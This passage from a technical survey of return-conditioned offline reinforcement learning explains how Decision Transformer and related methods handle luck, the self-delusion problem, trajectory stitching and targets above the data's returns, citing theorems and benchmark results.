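3. Consistent targets: after each step, the target falls by the reward just received, as it does in Decision Transformer's countdown.

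Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

The first term on the left is the requested return, averaged over starting states. $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return that the ideal model earns when it follows these targets.

The $1/\alpha$ on the right appears because selecting episodes that reach the target can raise the share of lucky ones. Something unusual happens in at most about $\varepsilon H$ of all episodes. If a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes reach the target, lucky ones could make up as much as $\varepsilon H/\alpha$ of the examples the model imitates. Each mistaken example can reduce the score by up to $H$ points, which gives the second factor of $H$.

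For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and one episode in ten reaches the target. With 10 steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, the bound is 120 points, more than the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

A small $\varepsilon$ alone does not guarantee a small shortfall. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 in the example where no target helps, successes become so rare that $\alpha$ falls to about 0.002. The bound is then 0.5025, and the actual shortfall is still 0.5. Dynamic programming does not need a nearly deterministic world. With unlimited data that cover the relevant states and actions, tabular Q-learning finds the best policy even in a very random one.

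In a fully deterministic world, $\varepsilon$ is zero and so is the bound. The ideal model then earns exactly what the user requests, provided the behaviour policy sometimes earned that return from the same starting state. If the user requests the best possible return from each starting state, the model's policy is optimal. The starting state itself may still be random, which suits a robot that begins each task in a different position. However, the user needs to know the best return, and it has to appear in the data. (How much data this takes is a separate problem, because $\alpha$ can be tiny.)

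### Replacing the return with an average

One remedy is to label each attempt with the average return of all attempts with the same behaviour. In the safe-payment example, every gamble gets the label 0.1, whether it won or lost, and every safe choice gets 0.9. In the example where no target helps, the better action gets 0.9 and the worse gets 0.1. Asking for 0.9 then selects the better action every time in both examples, even when that action makes up only a tenth of the log.

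Paster and colleagues prove when a label is safe to request. An ideal model with a memory of the episode reliably achieves a label if, and only if, the label gives no extra information about what the world will do next:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, a_t, \text{label}) = P(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, a_t).$$

In the safe-payment example, a return of 1 fails this test because the gamble always wins among the attempts with that label, and no policy could make that happen. The label "took the gamble" passes because those attempts also include the losses.

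With one decision, it is easy to group attempts by behaviour. In long episodes, almost no two attempts are identical, so Paster and colleagues trained a network to form the groups. Their method, ESPER, has three phases:

1. A clustering network reads a recorded trajectory and assigns it to a group. One helper network uses the group to predict the agent's actions, and another uses it to predict the next states. The clustering network learns to make the action predictions better and the state predictions worse.
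2. A further network learns the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned model trains on the log, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

Both predictions in the first phase are necessary. If the clustering network were trained only to hinder state prediction, it could put every trajectory in one group. If it were trained only to help predict actions, the groups could also contain information about luck.

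Paster and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. The gambling task had one action that always paid 1 and two gambles that lost money on average. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that it had a 20% chance of not playing in the rightmost column when it needed to. An agent could therefore win by playing well, or by stacking four pieces in that column if the opponent failed to block them. Half of the data came from a player that always stacked. In a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, the agent won by making a tile worth 128. The highest possible average is 1 on all three tasks, and each result is an average of three runs.

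| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (0.2 at most in the paper's text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The two figures for Decision Transformer on Connect Four can't both be right. The lower one is more plausible, because a small feed-forward network with ordinary return labels scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than either figure. On 2048, Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all 5 million logged steps than on 5% of them, as one would expect if luck was the problem. But it scored 0.93 on 2048 in Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests, so the size of ESPER's advantage probably depends on the set-up.

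ESPER shouldn't help in a deterministic world, where there is no luck to average out. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets it averaged 64.2, compared with 62.7 for Decision Transformer, and the scores varied a lot between runs.

The last phase of ESPER is plain imitation, but the labels now depend on several learned networks. The clustering needs a reasonably good model of how the world behaves, and Paster and colleagues warn that this kind of adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. The state predictor also predicts only next states, so the clustering can remove random rewards, like those in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, only if they show up in the next state.

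### Dichotomy of Control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that an average return can still merge very different behaviours. If two strategies have the same average, a model asked for that number may mix them and do worse than either. Their method gives the policy a learned code $z$ that describes the agent's future behaviour, and keeps information about luck out of the code. The constraint uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another:

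$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, a_t) = 0.$$

Once the history and the current action are known, the code must not help to predict the reward $r_t$ or the next state $s_{t+1}$. It may contain anything about the agent's later actions that doesn't reveal these. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the future part of a recorded trajectory into a code, and the policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the history and the code.
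2. A separate network measures how much the code helps to identify the true reward and next state. Training penalizes the encoder for any such help.
3. A value network learns the average return that followed each code. Another network learns which codes are likely from a given starting state.
4. To act, the program draws many likely codes, picks the one with the highest predicted return and gives it to the policy for the whole episode.

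The user doesn't have to name a target return. Yang and colleagues prove that the predicted return of each code equals the average return the policy earns with it, assuming that the networks have no errors and the world behaves as it did in the data. The proof doesn't guarantee that any of the codes describes the best possible behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also found a mistake in the first version of Paster and colleagues' theorem. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and one group contains the sequences 00 and 11. A policy that can't remember its first choice picks each option half the time at both steps, so half of its episodes are 01 or 10, which belong to a different group. This can happen even in a deterministic world. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy with memory, although ESPER scored just as well on their three tasks using a network without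 memory.

Yang and colleagues tested this directly on the example where no target helps, varying the probabilities and drawing logs of 1,000 attempts. Return-conditioning and filtered cloning chose the two actions about equally often, as the formula predicts. Dichotomy of Control almost always chose the better one.

Dichotomy of Control also tests its method on FrozenLake, a small grid of ice on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The data came from a trained agent that took random actions part of the time. With 30% random actions, Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, Decision Transformer had little advantage over behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. On simulated robots with added noise, Dichotomy of Control generally beat Decision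 Transformer, most clearly on the harder tasks. These comparisons show an advantage over other forms of imitation, but not over value-based methods such as conservative Q-learning.

An older way to learn such codes limits how much information about the future they contain. Yang and colleagues explain that this is a poor substitute because a tight limit removes information about the agent's actions, while a loose one lets the codes include information about luck. The older method did well on some tasks, but it needed careful tuning and failed on one robot arm with an unsuitable setting.

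The policy in Dichotomy of Control learns by imitation, but the program chooses the code by maximizing estimated value. It may therefore pick a code because the value network overestimates it, a risk that ordinary return-conditioning avoids. The value network does not bootstrap, since it learns from returns that agents actually obtained.

### Value and advantage labels

A designer could also label each recorded action with an estimate of its value or advantage. Whether this removes luck depends on how the designer calculates the label. The advantage labels in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* come from single attempts, so they still contain luck. The table shows such labels for the two examples, together with the action's average return.

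| Recorded attempt | Return | Return minus the state's average | Action's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe payment of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Winning gamble | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Success with the better action | 1 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Lucky success with the worse action | 1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

After subtracting the state's average, the winning gamble still has a higher label than the safe payment, and the lucky success still has the same label as the deserved one. Only the last column separates them. An advantage label can therefore correct for luck if it uses each action's average outcome, but not if it uses a single outcome. RECAP's robot labels likewise remove luck only to the extent that its value estimates average over it.

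To produce the labels in the last column, the designer has to train a network that predicts the average return for each state and action. The network can learn from the recorded returns without bootstrapping. But most states in a large problem appear only once, so the network has to average over similar states, and the labels then contain its prediction errors instead of luck. The averages still depend on how well the behaviour policy played the rest of the episode. Correcting that requires estimating values for a better policy, usually with dynamic programming.

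If each action's label is its exact average return, asking for the highest label in a state is the same as choosing the action with the highest value. The method is then no longer plain imitation, and a program could make the same choice with the value network alone. The imitation step is still useful when the values are uncertain, because it keeps the agent close to actions that appear in the log.

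When all the transition probabilities and rewards are known, dynamic programming computes the averages exactly, with no luck from sampling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat learning from samples in its simulations where the exact method was feasible. This comparison covers reinforcement learning in general, so it supports using averages but doesn't measure how much luck harms the results of return-conditioning.

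### When a model uses its own actions as evidence

Luck is one hidden factor that affects the score. Hidden factors cause another problem for sequence models because their input includes their own earlier actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this problem self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

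In this log, the chosen box always contains the prize. A model trained on it has no basis for preferring either box, so it picks each half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, and is wrong half the time. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model picks without that information, so its own choice isn't evidence.

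The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, meaning something imposed from outside that reveals nothing about its hidden causes. Let $\theta$ be the hidden factor, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. Ordinary conditioning gives

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

while an intervention leaves out the middle factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$.

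Ortega and colleagues show the effect with five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing. Before the pick, the probability that machine 3 was the best was 20%. If the model conditions on its own pick as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33% despite the loss. If the model treats the pick as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%.

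In simulations of 20 rounds, a model that conditioned on its own actions tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it mostly played a wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues treated the actions as interventions, the model played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation doesn't depend on them.

Decision Transformer's input also contains its own past actions, so it could make this mistake when the players in the log knew something that isn't in the log. Chen and colleagues guessed that the model uses the history to identify which player it is imitating. If so, one weak move could make the history look more like a weak player's and lead to more weak moves, although the return label may counteract this.

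Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to the request. The user chooses the target return, but the model processes it as if it were an observed outcome. In the safe-payment example, a request for 1 affects the model in the same way as reliable news that the gamble will win, and with such news gambling would be the right choice.

The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden factor, for example if the boxes are transparent. It also shrinks as informative observations accumulate. Otherwise, the designer can change the training so that the model takes its own actions but learns to predict what an expert who knows the hidden factor would have done. The expert must be available during training. A fixed log shows only what happened after the recorded action, not what would have followed a different one under the same hidden conditions. More data of the same kind doesn't solve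 this, and Ortega and colleagues described learning from such logs as an open problem. Economists face a similar difficulty because, as Rawat notes, people's recorded choices often correlate with unobserved causes of the outcome. They deal with it by adding assumptions about those causes or by finding variation in the choices that is unrelated to them.

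## Why rare successes and separate good parts are hard to use

Even in a deterministic environment, return-conditioning needs examples of the return that the user requests. Episodes with a high return may be so rare that no realistic log contains one. The log may also contain every part of a good episode, but never all in the same episode. Dynamic programming handles both problems much better because it learns from single steps, whereas a return label describes the entire remainder of an episode.

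### A good opening that looks bad

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic game of $H$ steps that begins with a choice between two openings. The behaviour policy chooses each opening half the time. After the good opening, the right move earns 1 point and the player can repeat it until the game ends, but the behaviour policy makes it only 10% of the time. After the bad opening, the right move earns half a point, and the behaviour policy makes it 50% of the time. Any wrong move ends the scoring.

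To earn $k$ points, a player needs $k$ right moves in a row after the good opening and $2k$ after the bad one. The behaviour policy therefore earns at least $k$ points with probability

$$0.1^k \text{ after the good opening}, \qquad 0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k \text{ after the bad one}.$$

For 5 points, that is 1 in 100,000 compared with about 1 in 1,000. A model asked for 5 points will nearly always choose the bad opening, and each further point multiplies the imbalance by 2.5.

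The good opening looks better only at returns above $H/2$, which the bad opening can't reach. The behaviour policy earns such returns with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for a game of 20 steps. In a log of 1,000 games, the best result will typically be two or three points after the good opening and about four and a half after the bad one, so filtered cloning would also copy the bad opening. Asking for 0 points favours the good opening, because the scoring usually ends right after it, but the model then also copies the wrong move and earns nothing.

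Dynamic programming only needs examples of the individual steps. About 5% of games contain the good opening followed by the right move, so a log of 100 games will almost certainly include one. From this example, the program can work out that the move earns a point and leaves the player in the same position, so repeating it is worth a point per step. (This relies on the rules being the same at every step.)

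### Return coverage and the amount of data

Theorem 1, the bound in the discussion of luck, compares the request with what an ideal model earns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 2 compares the ideal model, $\pi_f$, with a model $\hat\pi_f$ trained on limited data. It requires a return coverage of at least $\alpha$ in every state, not just at the start. It also assumes that the ideal model visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the behaviour policy does. Then

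$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L(\hat\pi)}.$$

Here $L(\hat\pi)$ is the KL divergence of the trained model's action probabilities from the ideal ones, averaged over the states and returns in the log. The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because this average covers all the returns, while the user requests only one. If one example in a hundred has the requested return, the error on those examples can be up to a hundred times the average.

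The bound is very loose. With 10 steps, $C = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it allows a shortfall of 1.4 points out of 10 even when the divergence is only a millionth of a nat. It also shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the amount of logged data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this bound with the best one they knew of for a method based on dynamic programming. That bound only requires the log to cover the states and actions the best policy would use. It doesn't contain $\alpha$ or depend on a well-chosen target. But for the version of the method that can run in practice, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the amount of data, which is slightly slower than the first bound.

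It also requires Bellman completeness, which means that if the network can represent a set of value estimates, it can also represent those estimates after one round of dynamic programming updates. A larger network doesn't necessarily satisfy this, because it can represent more sets of estimates and must also be able to represent the updated version of each one.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of problems in which the best policy and its values are simple but the rewards vary irregularly from state to state. A small return-conditioned network can represent the best policy however many states there are. A value network that satisfies Bellman completeness needs hidden units in proportion to the number of states, because updating a network that estimates zero everywhere gives the rewards themselves, which the network must then represent.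 The result favours return-conditioning only if the log contains an optimal trajectory. The theorem shows that Q-learning's guarantee requires the larger network, but Q-learning may also work without Bellman completeness.

### Two halves of a good episode

Stitching means combining good parts of different trajectories into one that is better than any in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show why return-conditioning has trouble with it, using two-step episodes from two sources of data:

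| Source | Start | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, half of its episodes | $s_0$ | Goes to $s_2$ | Takes the wrong action | 0 |
| First, the other half | $s_0$ | Goes elsewhere | Earns nothing | 0 |
| Second, all of its episodes | $s_1$ | Goes to $s_2$ | Takes the right action | 1 |

An agent starting in $s_0$ should go to $s_2$ and take the right action there. The log contains both steps, but never in the same episode. Dynamic programming assigns $s_2$ a value of 1, so going there from $s_0$ also has a value of 1.

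No target return reliably leads a return-conditioned model to the reward. No episode from $s_0$ earned 1, so the data don't determine what the model does there with a target of 1. With a target of 0, it goes to $s_2$ half the time. The countdown then leaves the target at 0, and a return of 0 from $s_2$ goes with the wrong action, so the agent never scores, however large the log is.

The user could raise the target to 1 when the agent reaches $s_2$, and the agent would succeed half the time. But this fails if the model conditions on its history, because every recorded episode that reached $s_2$ from $s_0$ continued with the wrong action.

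Zhou and colleagues prove that the problem affects every method that learns only from states, returns-to-go and actions, without history. For each such method, there is a deterministic world and a log covering every action in every state for which the method falls short of the best return by at least half of the largest possible reward for a single step. The proof uses two worlds with different rewards that produce the same training examples. The method can't distinguish the worlds, so it must do badly in at least one. They also prove that Decision Transformer can fail at stitching with any length of history.

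### Point masses, ants and pens

A neural network might still generalise to combinations that the log doesn't contain. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. In the easier of two datasets, some trajectories went up from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. The small network from *RvS*, conditioned on the return, did almost as well as value-based methods. Decision Transformer failed completely. It used its history to choose actions, so it kept moving upwards, as every recorded trajectory from the start had done.

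The harder dataset added trajectories that went right from the start. The small network then failed too, and did no better than filtered cloning. It had succeeded earlier by copying the usual behaviour until it reached a path to the goal, so the request had not produced the stitching. One of the two value-based methods also struggled on this dataset.

A separate experiment tested the effect of rarity by changing only the reward. The log contained 100 random walks that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was a region in the centre.

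| Reward | Return-conditioned models |
|---|---|
| 1 in the goal, decreasing gradually with distance | Did well, but worse than implicit Q-learning |
| 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | Had difficulty |
| 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | Did not achieve positive returns |

Implicit Q-learning is a comparatively stable value-based method for fixed datasets. In the last row, the ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring. Its return is then negative, and the trip to the goal is labelled a failure.

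On public benchmarks, value-based methods did better on most of the datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. Their lead was especially large in the ant mazes, where the recorded behaviour was highly random and success required stitching. Decision Transformer did best on a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations. These were good but imperfect and had frequent rewards, so the log contained high returns to imitate. One value-based method was very unstable with so little data, but value-based methods recovered on a dataset of 5,000 expert trajectories. Each result comes from only three runs, with settings tuned by trying out the policies.

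### Relabelling with learned values

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, correct the labels before training. They first train conservative Q-learning on the log, which gives an estimated value $\hat V(s)$ for each state. They then go backwards through each trajectory and compute a new return-to-go:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\bigl(R_t,\ \hat V(s_t)\bigr).$$

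If a better policy is estimated to earn more from $s_t$ than the recorded one did, the return labels for earlier steps use the higher amount. The estimates are deliberately low, so an estimate above the recorded return suggests that the recorded policy acted poorly from $s_t$ onward. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels.

In the three-state example, $s_2$ has a value of 1, so the step from $s_0$ to $s_2$ gets a label of 1 even though its episode failed. The wrong action in $s_2$ keeps its label of 0. Requesting 1 now selects the right action in both states, although a model that conditions on its history could still fail in $s_2$.

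Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in simulated mazes with a reward only at the goal. A score of 100 matches an expert.

| Maze | Conservative Q-learning | Decision Transformer | With relabelling | With discounted relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The last column corrects a mismatch between Conservative Q-learning's estimates and the returns in the log. The estimates were discounted, which reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay, but the returns weren't, so the estimates were often too low to replace them. Discounting both fixed this, but the large maze needed a different discount rate. Yamagata and colleagues chose such settings by testing policies in the mazes, which a purely offline method can't do.

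They also tested stitching directly by removing the best trajectories from a Hopper dataset. Conservative Q-learning generally scored higher than the best remaining trajectory, but Decision Transformer never did. The relabelled version also beat the best remaining trajectory once they had removed a large enough share, and came close to conservative Q-learning with the top 40% or 50% removed.

Relabelling brings back bootstrapping and its errors. On one Walker dataset with all the reward at the end, conservative Q-learning overestimated the value of most states. Relabelling with its estimates reduced Decision Transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6, and a more cautious setting raised it only to 46.9.

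### Forgetting an unsuccessful start

In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) keep the recorded labels and vary how much history the model reads. They add an output that estimates the highest return that can follow a given history. They train it with expectile regression, a form of squared-error fitting that here penalizes underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates. Before each action, the program computes this estimate for histories of several lengths and uses the length with the highest estimate.

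In the three-state example, the full history on arrival in $s_2$ predicts a return of 0, while $s_2$ alone predicts 1. The program therefore drops the history and takes the right action. But it still reaches $s_2$ only half the time, because the labels in $s_0$ don't favour going there.

Over six locomotion datasets, the method averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for Decision Transformer and 66.7 for implicit Q-learning. The real gain over Decision Transformer is probably smaller, because other groups have obtained much higher scores with the standard Decision Transformer on some of these datasets. In a fairer test on eight datasets, the same network averaged 71.3 with a variable history and 63.5 with a fixed history of 20 steps.

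Stitching may not explain all of this improvement. The gains were largest on data from policies of mixed quality, but Wu and colleagues found less frequent stitching there than in data from a single policy, because the trajectories shared fewer states. They suggest that the method also keeps poor trajectories from worsening its choice of actions. Searching over history lengths slows the selection of each action, which could matter for real-time control.

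### Generating the missing trajectories

Zhou and colleagues add new trajectories to the log. They train one network to predict how the environment responds to actions and another to imitate the behaviour policy. They then run the second network inside the first to generate trajectories, and train a return-conditioned model on them. Both networks learn by supervised learning, so the method needs neither bootstrapping nor Bellman completeness.

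Suppose the two sources in the three-state example contribute equal numbers of episodes. Two-thirds of the visits to $s_2$ then end with the right action. An imitator starting in $s_0$ reaches $s_2$ half the time, so a third of its simulated episodes earn 1, and requesting a return of 1 now produces the right action in both states. The method is less useful when success is rare. In the 20-step game, the program would still need about ten billion simulated games to produce a return above $H/2$. The method also depends on the accuracy of the learned world model, and errors can accumulate over long simulated episodes. Zhou and colleagues report that it outperformed value-based methods and others that use learned world models on several simulated robot tasks.

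When the label is a goal, a designer can augment the data without a world model, as Ghugare and colleagues proposed in 2024. If two recorded trajectories pass through similar states, the program can label early steps of one with a goal that the other reached later. The aim is to handle pairs of starts and goals that never occurred in the same trajectory, which is a form of combinatorial generalization. The new label is wrong if the two states look similar but the agent can't get from one trajectory to the other.

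### Requesting the best recorded return at every step

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, change the request and leave the training alone. Their method, Reinforced RCSL, abandons the countdown. At each step $h$, it asks for the highest return-to-go that any trajectory in the data earned from the current state $s$ at that step:

$$f^*(s,h) = \max_{\tau:\, s_h = s} g_h(\tau), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s,h) = P\bigl(a \mid s,h,f^*(s,h)\bigr).$$

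Here $g_h(\tau)$ is the return-to-go of trajectory $\tau$ at step $h$. Suppose three trajectories start in the same state and earn 80, 81 and 75. An ordinary request for 81 makes the model follow the second trajectory to the end. Under the new rule, if the second trajectory reaches a state from which another trajectory earned more, the model switches to that other trajectory.

Liu and colleagues prove that this policy earns at least as much on average as an ideal model following any countdown that the data support. Their proof assumes a deterministic world. The policy starts on a trajectory with the highest recorded return and leaves it only for one with a higher return-to-go, so switching can't reduce the total.

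They also give a guarantee for a finite log of $N$ trajectories in a deterministic world. It has four assumptions:

1. The model chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$, whose log-probabilities differ by at most $b$. The best policy in the set has an average KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from the true action probabilities.
2. From each state, the behaviour policy earns the highest recorded return with probability at least $\alpha$.
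3. The new policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the behaviour policy does.
4. The log is large enough to contain the highest return from every state with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le O\!\left(\frac{C H^2}{\alpha}\left[\sqrt{b}\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right]\right),$$

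where $O$ hides a constant factor. The bound has the same form as the one for ordinary return-conditioning, but it measures the shortfall from a better policy. The factor $1/\alpha$ remains, so the method doesn't solve the problem of rare successes. In the log of 1,000 games, the highest recorded return would still belong to the bad opening.

It also solves only half of the three-state example. The highest recorded return is 0 from $s_0$ and 1 from $s_2$, so the agent reaches $s_2$ half the time and then takes the right action. To improve on this, Liu and colleagues relabel the trajectories in repeated backward passes. Pass $k$ uses the formula

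$$g_h^{k} = r_h + \max\bigl(f^*_{k-1}(s_{h+1},h+1),\ g_{h+1}^{k}\bigr),$$

where $f^*_{k-1}$ is the highest label from each state after the previous pass. One pass gives the step from $s_0$ to $s_2$ a label of 1, and the ideal model then succeeds every time. In a deterministic world, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes.

This is almost the same formula that Yamagata and colleagues use, but with the best label found so far instead of a learned value. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from dynamic programming because each pass uses returns already found to be achievable, not optimal values. But it still computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow it, so the stronger guarantee effectively comes from adding dynamic programming.

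Neither version corrects for luck. In the safe-payment example, the highest recorded return is 1, so the method would always gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their target policy can be arbitrarily bad in environments with random outcomes.

In large problems, most states appear only once, so a network has to estimate the highest return. Expectile regression can produce a return that never occurred. For example, if nine in ten trajectories from a state earn 0 and the tenth earns 1, the expectile at level 0.99 is about 0.92. Quantile regression, which estimates the value below which a chosen share of the returns fall, would give exactly 1 at the same level. The right level depends on how rare the best return is. In a small maze, a level of 0.95 was enough for stitching when 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, but stitching required 0.99 when only 1% did.

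On the standard locomotion tasks, the small network from *RvS* averaged 66.9 with the new rule and quantile regression, compared with 58.2 for the best of three fixed targets. Choosing the best target separately for each dataset would have given 65.2, so the main advantage was not having to tune the target. In the two medium-sized ant mazes, the small network scored at most 0.5 out of 100 with the new rule, and a Decision Transformer version scored at most 3.4. When Liu and colleagues added a learned Q-function to training, the score on one of these mazes rose to about 50.

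## Asking for a higher score than the data contain

A user can give a return-conditioned model any number as its target. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 episodes, of which 200 earned 50 points, two earned 90 and none earned more. The model has 200 episodes to imitate when asked for 50 points but only two when asked for 90, and those two may have been lucky. When asked for 120, it has none, so its actions depend on how the network extrapolates from lower returns.

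### How networks respond to unseen targets

Suppose a robot has thrown a ball with forces between 20 and 60 newtons, and the ball travelled half a metre for each newton. A model that predicts the force from the distance can learn that the force in newtons is twice the distance in metres. If someone then asks for 40 metres, the model predicts 80 newtons, and the robot throws the ball further than in any throw in the data. This works only while the relation between force and distance stays the same. Requests above 50 metres bring no further gain if the motors can't exert more than 100 newtons, and they make the throws worse if the hand loses its grip above that force.

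Returns rarely depend on a single quantity like this. A walking robot may get a higher return by going faster, but it may fall if it pushes harder than in any recorded run.

In the three-action example, every score is 0 or 1, but a user can still enter a target of 2. Consider two networks that both reproduce the ideal policy at 0 and at 1. In the first, the logarithm of each action's probability, before rescaling, changes linearly with the label. At a target of 2, it takes the third action 95% of the time and succeeds in 77% of attempts, up from 46% at a target of 1. The second network's response flattens above 1, so its success rate stays at 46%. Both networks have the same training loss, so a designer can't tell from the log which one they have.

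This problem doesn't arise when the label has a fixed set of values, because the model never has to extrapolate to a new one. The best label for RECAP's robots is "positive", and many recorded actions have it. But the user can't ask for more than typical positive behaviour, even if some positive actions were far better than others. The guidance method described below gets around this limit.

### Requested and obtained returns

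Srivastava and colleagues gave a trained LunarLander agent a range of target returns and averaged its actual return over 100 episodes for each. The requested and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98. The agent had retained what it learned earlier about scoring less, even though most of its later training used episodes close to the maximum return. Some other agents did not produce very low returns on request. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two returns are equal, since an agent that always earned half the requested return would have a correlation of 1.

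Kumar and colleagues plotted how often each target occurred with each result after about 2,000 rounds of training. Returns and advantages were both usually close to their targets. However, the targets came from the distribution the program was using to collect data, which follows the best results so far. The test therefore provides little evidence about requests far above the data, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may or may not generalise to higher returns.

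Decision Transformer's returns rose with the target return on every task that Chen and colleagues plotted. On Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker, the returns matched the target almost perfectly. On Seaquest, the model earned more than the best episode in its data when the target was high enough. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

The size of the Seaquest gain is hard to judge because the paper probably reports target returns and game scores on different scales. It gives the main Seaquest target as 1,450 and describes this as about five times the best return in the data, which puts that best return near 290. But cloning without a label averaged 969 points, and a clone is unlikely to average more than three times the best episode it learned from. Qbert has the same discrepancy, with a best return of about 500 and a clone that averaged 2,464.

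The locomotion results show more clearly what happens when good episodes are missing. Chen and colleagues asked the model for expert-level returns on Hopper and Walker, whichever dataset it had trained on. Half the episodes in the medium-expert data typically earn returns that high, but the medium policy usually earns far less.

| Dataset | Cloning, no label | Decision Transformer, expert-level target |
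|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 79.6 | 107.6 |
| Walker medium-expert | 36.6 | 108.1 |
| Hopper medium | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Walker medium | 77.3 | 74.0 |

On Walker, the same request nearly tripled the score when the data included expert episodes but didn't raise it otherwise. Performance on the medium datasets levelled off at about the level of cloning and didn't collapse. The medium data come from a single policy, so the returns may have varied too little for the network to learn much from the label. The comparison with cloning is also imperfect because the clones were feed-forward networks, not transformers.

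If a network responds strongly to its label, its performance could fall, rather than level off, as the requested score rises. When the request multiplies the network's internal signals, as in upside-down reinforcement learning, a target several times larger than any in training could produce signals outside the range the network was trained on. This possibility is a reason for caution, but it is inferred from the design rather than measured.

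### Choosing the target

A common choice of target return is the highest return in the dataset. That return may have been due to luck, or it may be possible only from an unusually favourable starting state. Designers can instead tune the target by running the policy or, if they collect new data, raise it as results improve.

A reasonable target can also become impossible during an episode. If a LunarLander agent starts with a target of 250 points and loses 100, the countdown raises the target to 350, which may be more than any landing can earn. Srivastava and colleagues therefore capped the target during evaluation at an estimate of the highest achievable return. Among the common benchmarks, they had seen this problem only on LunarLander.

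Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on expert and non-expert play from many games to predict returns as well as actions. The target return comes from the model's own predictions. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains that a person therefore doesn't need to specify the return, as they do with the original Decision Transformer. The multi-game version also includes immediate rewards in its sequence.

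At each step, the program multiplies the predicted probability of each return $R$ by a factor that favours high returns:

$$P(R \mid \text{history, expert}) \propto P(R \mid \text{history})\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

The limits $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ put the returns on a common scale, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the program favours high ones. The program draws a return from the adjusted distribution, then draws an action conditioned on that return. Suppose the range is 0 to 100, $\kappa$ is 10, and the model predicts a return of 20 with probability 0.6, 60 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.1. The program then draws 100 about 95% of the time and 60 about 5%.

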